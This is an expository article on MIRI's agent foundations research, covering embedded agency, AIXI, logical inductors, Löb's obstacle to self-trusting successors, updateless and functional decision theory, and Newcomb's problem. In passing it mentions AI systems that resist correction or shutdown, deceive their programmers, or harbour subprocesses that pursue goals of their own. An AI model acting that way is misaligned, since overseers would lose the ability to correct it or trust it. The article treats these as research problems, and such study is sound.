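# MIRI's research on agent foundations and embedded agency, and how the institute ended it

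## Embedded agency and the research programme built around it

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research that seeks exact definitions and theorems about agents, their reasoning and their choices. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a chess program. Practitioners see the research as groundwork for alignment, the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, turned to this work in 2013 and kept a team on it until mid-2024. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Nate Soares were among its main contributors. Much of the work concerns a difficulty that Garrabrant and Demski call embedded agency. A real agent is part of the world it models and changes, and it is smaller than that world, but the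 usual theories of rational choice assume that neither is true.

### The agent outside its world

The standard model consists of an agent and an environment. At each step the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number the agent tries to maximize over time. Nothing else passes between them. In *Embedded Agency*, a paper based on their 2018 blog posts, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and acts only through the controller. The player never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game.

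AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent of this kind. At step $k$ of a run that ends at step $m$, it chooses its action by the following rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$ and represents one hypothesis about the environment, taking the actions $a$ and printing observations $o$ and rewards $r$. AIXI considers every program that fits its history so far and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. To look ahead, AIXI alternates sums, which average over what the environment might send back, with maxima,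 which select the best available action at each later step. It then takes the current action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI cannot appear in its own hypotheses. Every program $q$ takes AIXI's actions as input from outside. It describes how the world responds to an action but not the physical process that produced the action, so no hypothesis covers an event in the world that changes how AIXI chooses. Every hypothesis is also a computable program, while AIXI is uncomputable because no algorithm can work out in general which programs will ever print the required output. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances.

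Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it defines rationality in terms of an agent far bigger than the world it has to learn about. They do not fault it for the fact that nobody expects to run it.

A robot's processor, memory and motors are objects in the room it is trying to model, so a complete model of the room would have to include the memory that holds the model. The robot can inspect and alter its own machinery, which is made of the same kind of material as everything else in the room. Even its input and output channels are a simplification. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell that used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator circuit. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from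 nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would have ruled that solution out.

### Four problems for an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant split the subject into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They warn that the four are heavily entangled.

Decision theory is the study of what it means to choose the best action. In the standard model, a function maps actions to outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the best outcome. An embedded agent has no such function. It has one world, in which it will take one action, so to compare options it needs counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if it took an action that it may not in fact take. If the agent already knows that it will not take action $A$, then $P(A) = 0$, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome $B$ given $A$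 gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant's example is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where only the money matters. The agent is a program that knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given a long enough search, it always takes the five, although one would expect it to take the ten.

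The agent takes the five because it can prove the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If this sentence had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent's formal system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong formal system proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", it also proves $P$. So the agent finds a proof and rejects the ten, even though the second half of the sentence is true only because the agent rejects the ten.

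*Embedded Agency* also has a counterexample to the seemingly obvious remedy of adding randomness. The agent would occasionally take an unexpected action and so learn from experience what each action brings. In the counterexample, such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft may go unpunished, so the agent would learn that stealing is profitable, though a settled disposition to steal would keep it from getting the job. Other agents' ability to copy or predict the agent causes trouble throughout decision theory. MIRI's best-known response is functional decision theory (FDT), the rule that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it.

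Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees for this method assume that the true world is on the list, a condition called realizability. Without it, the agent still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis on its list, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. It may also get causes wrong, which matters for an agent that has to act.

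An agent inside the world also changes the world by modelling it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who must chart the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map can be accurate. A similar problem arises when two players of rock-paper-scissors try to predict each other.

Researchers have solved part of this problem. The simplest idea is to let AIXI's universal prior predict the agent's actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, the resulting predictions fail even in a world that merely echoes each action back. They could not determine whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. A rescaled version of the prior, however, learns any deterministic environment.

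MIRI researchers had found a more thorough repair in 2015, the reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device, and it answers at random where any fixed answer would lead to contradiction. It lets an AIXI-like agent consider hypotheses that contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google project that Hutter co-authored, extended the construction to agents that predict their own actions as part of the universe, and proved that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another. So the boundary between agent and world is no longer the obstacle it was for AIXI. The size problem remains, since agents built on reflective oracles still have unlimited computing power.

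A real agent has to cope with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what it already knows but has not yet worked out. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box containing an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still not know which chute the ball will take. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's main result on the problem, from 2016, is the logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit.

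Robust delegation concerns an agent that passes its goals to something more capable, which may be a machine it builds or its own future self after years of learning. AIXI never faces this problem because its way of reasoning is fixed from the start. An agent that knows all logical consequences would not find it hard either, since it could work out in advance everything its successor will do. A limited agent has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Tiling, a related term, refers to an agent's ability to approve a successor or modified self that reasons and chooses by the same standards. Löb's theorem is an obstacle here too, because an agent that trusts its successor merely because they reason the same way can become inconsistent.

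The problem looks no easier from the successor's side. *Embedded Agency* uses the example of helping a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have any, or may think in categories that make no sense to an adult. The helper could also choose questions that make the toddler seem to want nearly anything. Giving the helper a measurable stand-in for the goal isn't safe either, because heavy optimisation tends to break the link between the measure and the goal. This is Goodhart's law. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a tall team that plays somewhat worse than hoped.

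Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. The standard model treats choosing the best action as a single step with no internal parts, but a real agent must break its task up. If an agent building a house starts a subprocess devoted only to stairs, the subprocess may pursue stairs at the expense of the house. Subprocesses that the agent creates deliberately are probably the easier case. Any powerful search through a rich space of programs can also turn up a program that pursues a goal of its own, and the search will keep that program as long as it scores well. The standard example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans, who invented birth control.

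Suppose a program must never print a zero, and nobody can understand its code. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a zero, the longest wait before the first one grows with length faster than any computable function. In the worst case, then, no practical amount of testing can show that the program is safe.

### The earlier agenda

Most of these problems were already on MIRI's list. Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the institute's first technical agenda, which came out in December 2014. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it refers to six supporting papers. The agenda started from what an engineer would need. Its largest part, on "highly reliable agent designs", covered realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. A part on error tolerance covered how to make a system corrigible, meaning that it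 would not resist correction or shutdown. The part on value specification covered how a system could learn what its operators want.

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that few others were working on and where immediate progress seemed possible. They also wanted topics that people could not safely leave to AI systems. Asking an AI system to work out how to stop AI systems from deceiving their programmers, for instance, would be circular.

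MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows how the old topics map onto the new ones. It also gives the institute's scores for its own progress in 2015, 2016 and 2017, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable").

| Earlier topic | 2018 problem | Progress in 2015, 2016, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and induction by embedded agents | Embedded world-models | 5, 5, 2 |
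| Decision theory | Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation (mostly) | 3, 4, 4 |
| Error tolerance | Robust delegation (mostly) | 1, 1, 2 |
| Value specification | Robust delegation (mostly) | 1, 2, 1 |
| None | Subsystem alignment | New in 2018 |

In these self-assessments, MIRI judged that its research went best on abstract reasoning and worst on the topics closest to human control and human values. The assessments mainly reflect the biggest result of each year.

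Apart from adding subsystem alignment, the 2018 version mostly changed the motivation. In a comment on *Embedded Agents*, the post that opened the series, Garrabrant called it a "refactoring" of the old agenda. It treated what had looked like separate things worth knowing for alignment as parts of one puzzle about how agents can exist inside the world at all. Garrabrant compared the difference between agent foundations and other alignment research to that between science and engineering. Most alignment researchers start from a plan for a safe system and look for its flaws, whereas his team was accumulating understanding in the hope that the problem would come to look easier. He acknowledged that this approach was more likely to succeed if advanced AI was far off.

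### Why MIRI expected theory to help

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to explain what they hoped to achieve. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to build, but it defines what a practical chess program is approximating. They thought general intelligence had no counterpart to Shannon's tree, and that without one nobody could say exactly why a given system should be expected to behave well.

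MIRI later used the word "deconfusion" for this aim. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, defines it as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which an undergraduate can now handle using concepts developed later. He wrote that solutions to the problems of embedded agency would give the people who eventually build an aligned AI a clearer view of the task, though they would not directly tell anyone how to build one. Demski and Garrabrant likewise worried that developers would be working with the wrong basic concepts, not that some future system would cause a disaster by being "bad at counterfactuals".

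Supporters expected different things from the theory. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments for it. The most modest is that the research is of some use to AI safety. The second, deconfusion, is that alignment is hopeless without clearer concepts. The third, which is bolder, is that the theory will be precise enough to build at least one safe agent from the ground up. The boldest is that it will be able to predict the behaviour of any agent, including one produced by opaque machine learning. MIRI's public case was mainly about deconfusion, but Demski had also said that he expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point.

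### MIRI's research from 2013 to 2020

Before 2013 MIRI put much of its effort into outreach and building a community around the risks of AI. Early that year it began to focus more exclusively on technical research, and according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* it produced about as much public technical work in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) hoped to turn philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Shannon had done for information. One speaker in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a discussion with a grantmaker, said MIRI had to start making technical progress because no one else would.

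MIRI first changed course in July 2016, when it announced a second agenda, on alignment for advanced machine-learning systems, in *New paper* (2016). It planned to divide its time about equally between the two agendas, and that month it renamed the 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish them.

In 2017 MIRI began a further set of projects that relied much more on programming. Soares described them the following year, but only in outline, because MIRI had decided to keep new results private by default. The staff were writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions about alignment. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning, that people could understand from the start. Soares considered the work a new attempt to resolve the same confusions. Good engineers could also contribute to it, whereas agent foundations had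 depended on a rare type of mathematician. The new projects took priority until late 2020, while Garrabrant and Demski continued to work on embedded agency.

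## Reasoning under logical uncertainty

The logical inductor, MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty, also opened a new route to tiling, where Löb's theorem had blocked the earlier attempts.

### Why ordinary probability theory fails

Someone who has never computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%, but this violates the laws of probability. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same law requires a probability of 0. Anyone who follows this law must therefore give every theorem probability 1 from the start, and so has nothing left to learn by thinking.

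*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Later authors proposed suspending the law until someone has proved the implication. That leaves open the main question, which is what the probabilities should be before the proof.

The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that this argument tacitly assumes the bookie knows exactly as much as the bettor. A bookie who has computed a digit of pi, say, can take money from a bettor who hasn't, but this only shows that the bookie has done more arithmetic. Garrabrant and his co-authors kept the betting argument but required only that no bookie with limited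 computing power be able to win an unlimited amount.

### The logical induction criterion

The definition begins with a deductive process, a program that produces a growing series of finite lists of sentences:

$$D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$$

For example, $D_n$ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The sets $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ are then like the daily output of a slow theorem prover.

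The reasoner's beliefs on day $n$ are a price list $\mathbb{P}_n$, which gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at the listed prices.

A trader has a strategy for each day, which sets its orders to buy or sell shares of sentences at the current prices. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. These orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the number of shares ordered.

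Traders' bets must vary continuously with price so that the market can handle self-referential sentences. An example is a sentence that says, in effect, "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and everyone should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling would make money at any price, but a continuous trader must pass through some price at which it does neither.

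To judge a trader's success, one adds up its cash and shares. Their value depends on which sentences are true, and on day $n$ that is still partly unknown. Call an assignment of true and false to all sentences a plausible world if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything in $D_n$. A trader $T$ exploits the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

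is bounded below but not above. Here $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ is what the trader gained and gave up on day $i$, and $\mathbb{W}(\dots)$ is the value of the total in world $\mathbb{W}$. In other words, the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains exceed every sum. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any series of price lists that meets it is a logical inductor.

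Suppose the market prices a statement and its negation at 0.60 each. A trader sells one share of each and receives 1.20. In every plausible world exactly one of the two is true, so the trader owes 1.00 and keeps 0.20. The profit is the same whichever statement is true, and the trader doesn't need to wait for a proof. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the sale daily, it has gained $0.20n$ after $n$ days with no risk of loss, so it exploits the market.

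If the prices were wrong on a single day, the trader would gain 0.20 once, and the criterion would permit that. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that replacing a logical inductor's prices with nonsense on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor. The criterion rules out only mistakes that an efficient trader can keep profiting from forever.

Traders can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "$A$ or $B$" but neither $A$ nor $B$ separately. A trader that buys ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten of $B$ at 30 cents spends \$5. Once "$A$ or $B$" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

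### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs a logical inductor for any deductive process. It sets prices on logical sentences so that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

1. **List the traders.** A program can generate a list on which every efficient trader appears. On day $n$ the algorithm considers the first $n$.
2. **Cap their budgets.** It runs a copy of each trader with a budget of \$1, another with \$2, and so on, and scales back any order that could take a copy's losses past its budget. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so for some copy the cap never matters.
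3. **Pool them.** It adds up all the copies' orders, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The pool can then lose at most $\sum_{k,b} b \cdot 2^{-k-b} = 2$ dollars. If any one trader could make unlimited gains, so could the pool, because the losses of the others cannot cancel them.
4. **Find prices that leave the pool almost nothing.** On day $n$ the algorithm looks for prices at which the pool's order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

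Such prices always exist. One can adjust any list of prices by raising the price of whatever the pool would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Since the pool's order is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only sentences that cost \$1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to limit the pool's gain on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars. Over all days the pool gains at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$ dollar, so neither the pool nor any single trader exploits the market.

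### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed. In most of the proofs, they show that if the property failed, some efficient trader could make money from the failure forever.

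The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 50 cents and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least ten cents on each swing. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the complete and consistent ways mathematics could be. Theorems converge to 1, refutable sentences to 0, and sentences that the axioms leave open to values strictly in between.

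Neither result is very impressive alone. An algorithm that Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit, and a program that simply waits for proofs will eventually assign 1 to every theorem. What sets logical inductors apart is that they get ahead of the proofs. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however hard they are to prove. Then

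$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though no proof covers all inputs at once. Running the program on input $n$ would settle that case, but might take far longer than $n$ days. A logical inductor still comes to price "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" near 1 by day $n$. Otherwise, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the underpriced shares and waiting for each computation to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

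When there is no pattern to find, a logical inductor's probabilities approach the frequencies. In a sequence of digits of π at rapidly growing positions, for example, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10% if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out places where a 7 is more or less likely than usual. This is the sensible guess that probability theory forbade, but the result applies only to the sequence as a whole, and no theorem covers a particular digit such as the 87,653rd.

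The calibration theorem compares prices with how often the sentences are true. It covers sequences of sentences that can be written down quickly and that the axioms can settle. If infinitely many sentences in such a sequence are priced between 75% and 85% on their assigned day, and the share of them that are true converges, it converges to a value in that range. The share may not converge, because sentences can come in ever larger blocks that are true or false together. A price of 50% may be right for every sentence in a block of a billion, but the prices will still look badly calibrated if the whole block turns out true.

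Logical inductors can also reason about themselves. They learn their own current prices and price the paradoxical sentence above ever closer to 50 cents. They trust their later beliefs, roughly in the sense that today's price for a sentence, conditional on its price on some later day being above $p$, is at least about $p$. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic also comes to believe that its axioms yield no proof of a contradiction up to any length that a program can compute, but it never becomes certain that no such proof exists at all.

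### What it leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches through vast numbers of price lists and has to consider more traders every day. Its guarantees concern what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so they don't apply to any particular day. An agent facing a decision also needs to think about the sentences relevant to it, and a logical inductor has no procedure for choosing what to think about.

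Another gap concerns what would follow if a false statement were true. A mathematician can say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves that are not modular. Formal logic allows any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. Logical inductors have conditional prices, which behave well when the condition is consistent with the axioms. But when the condition is false, a bet that depends on it never pays out, so traders can't profit by correcting an unreasonable price. Garrabrant and colleagues left the question open. It matters for an embedded agent's counterfactuals because "I take the other action" can be a false statement of this kind.

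### Löb's theorem and the obstacle to tiling

Before logical induction, MIRI studied tiling with agents that act only on proofs. Löb's theorem, which also produced the five-dollar mistake in *Embedded Agency*, makes this very difficult. In symbols, with $\Box\varphi$ for the arithmetical sentence that $\varphi$ has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) and $\vdash$ for "proves", the theorem is:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi.$$

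Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI safety* that the condition concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what people believe about PA from outside. People naturally think that whatever PA proves is true, but PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S" for a particular sentence S only if it can prove S anyway.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". Suppose PA proves $\psi$. Then PA also proves that $\psi$ is provable, and combining the two gives a proof of $\varphi$. PA can carry out this argument internally, so it proves "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is provable". By assumption it also proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". Together these give "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$", which is $\psi$. So PA proves $\psi$, and by the first step it also proves $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes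 Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff set out the consequence for self-modifying agents in 2013. It takes five steps:

1. An agent takes an action only if it has proved, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. The successor is more capable, so the agent cannot work out in advance what it will do.
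3. The agent does know that if the successor takes some action $b$, the successor will have a proof in $T$ that $b$ is safe.
4. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, the agent needs to prove "if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves that $b$ is safe. The agent would have to check every action beforehand, which is what it cannot do.

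The agent also cannot adopt the principle that everything its own system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, that system would then prove every sentence, including the false ones.

The simplest partial solution is to let the successor use a weaker system. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, proposed that an agent should believe, from outside its logic, that its logic is sound. It could then accept proofs from any agent that uses the same logic. A reply to the post objected that this only creates a new system, which trusts the old one but still not itself. An agent with the new system can safely build a successor with the old one, but that successor faces the same problem when it builds its own, so each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before. MIRI researchers also devised a version called parametric polymorphism, in which all generations share the same axioms.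 The axioms mention an unspecified number, and each agent accepts its successor's conclusions only with that number reduced by one. This avoids visibly weaker axioms, but the agents still don't fully trust their own reasoning.

Real agents can search only for proofs of limited length, and the theory for this case is less complete. Suppose the statement "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" has a proof $k$ symbols long. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of $\varphi$ may then have to be.

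### Tiling with probabilities

Also in 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would tile. Logical induction made that prospect more concrete by providing a computable reasoner that trusts its later beliefs without contradiction. It avoids the paradoxes because this trust is approximate and holds only in the long run. Sam Eisenstat used logical induction to prove a restricted result, in which an agent built on a logical inductor comes to trust its own later choices over any alternative series of actions that a program can compute efficiently. The proof assumed that the agent's counterfactuals were already sound.

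Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published three further theorems in March 2025, which they call sketches. These concern agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should take the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation. A policy $\pi$ states what to do after each possible observation $o$. Dai's original rule, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, and the later UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

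$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value according to the agent's original beliefs.

UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming only fairness, which means that the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on whether it modified itself to do it. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since an environment could give agents a lower payoff for staying as they are. Given fairness, every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart without it that behaves the same way and does just as well. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one computation, so no earlier self has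 to trust a later one.

UDT 1.0 does decide step by step, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets \$10 for green twice, \$5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and get only \$5. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. Under this condition and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The paper calls the condition "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

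The third theorem replaces that condition with more detailed ones. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0 but need not know what it will choose. Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and cannot force further modifications. Making a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and later acting as it would have required. The agent also expects that the action that looks best at one decision point will still be best when the agent takes the other decision point into account.

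The remaining assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", is the most demanding. The agent must expect its best pair of choices to be worth at least the true maximum, even though it doesn't know which pair that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Still, this agent trusts its later self by reasoning about how that self decides, which was the goal of tiling research. All three theorems show only that the agent has no positive reason to change itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

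*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the chess-move assumption. If the agent can misjudge the value of its best pair by up to $\varepsilon$, its preference for any self-modification is at most $\varepsilon$, and for an agent that learns over many rounds the error averages out to zero. The result covers a UDT 1.0 agent that reasons with Eisenstat's modified logical inductor, and it assumes the agent's beliefs meet some further coherence conditions. The main version also requires the agent's beliefs about its choices at different decision points to be independent. Dropping this requirement means either accepting a weaker standard of optimal choice or requiring the agent to explore.

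Demski has also continued the work. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The 2025 theorems treat self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended. In the second paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation.

No one has yet proved a tiling theorem for a UDT agent that reasons as an ordinary logical inductor, without extra conditions on its beliefs. UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. To plan for its future states of belief, the agent also needs probabilities for sentences that write those states out in full, which are far longer than any sentence it has yet assigned a probability. Eisenstat proposed the modified logical inductor to deal with these long sentences. Demski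 and Martín Soto had already specified a version of UDT for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues considered it not very good, and it led to no tiling theorem. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski was still looking for an achievable next theorem. He considered the need for a prior, meaning a fixed set of original beliefs, a real drawback of UDT, partly because it is unclear which mathematical truths the prior should already contain.

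Even a complete tiling theorem would not make self-improvement safe if the agent started with the wrong goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that an agent can modify itself in a way that improves its performance on a proxy measure but worsens it on the true one, even though its goals never change.

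## Decision theory for agents that can be predicted or copied

Sam Eisenstat's tiling proof assumed that the agent already had sound counterfactuals, so that it knew what would follow from each action it could take. Sound counterfactuals are hardest to achieve when the world contains copies of the agent or someone who can predict it. Suppose a woman and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does, sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets \$1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets \$1,000. If only one defects, she gets \$1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, the woman gains \$1,000 by defecting. But because they reason alike, they will make the same choice, and both do far better if they cooperate.

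### Three decision theories

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out three rules for such cases. Under each rule the agent picks the action with the highest expected value. The rules differ in how the agent should imagine taking an action:

$$\text{Evidential (EDT):}\quad \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}(V \mid x,\ \text{Act}=a)$$

$$\text{Causal (CDT):}\quad \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}(V \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{Act}=a))$$

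$$\text{Functional (FDT):}\quad \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(F(x)=a))$$

Here $x$ is what the agent has observed, $V$ is the value of the outcome, and $F$ is the function the agent computes to decide.

An EDT agent evaluates an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. A CDT agent counts only the action's effects, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which changes the action and everything causally downstream of it and holds everything else fixed. An FDT agent instead considers changing the output of its decision function, along with everything that depends on that output, such as a twin's choice or an accurate prediction.

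In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence, which need not be causal. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, an FDT agent ignores that as mere correlation. In the twins' dilemma, CDT agents defect, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate.

### Newcomb's problem

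The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds \$1,000, and an opaque box B holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time sets the contents of B and leaves. She puts the million in B only if she predicts that the agent will not take A.

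On average, people who take one box get

$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000,$$

and people who take both get

$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$1{,}001{,}000 = \$11{,}000.$$

EDT and FDT agents therefore take only B. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in B. If B is full with probability $p$, taking only B has an expected value of $p \times \$1{,}000{,}000$, and taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more, whatever $p$ is. The CDT agent therefore takes both and usually leaves with \$1,000.

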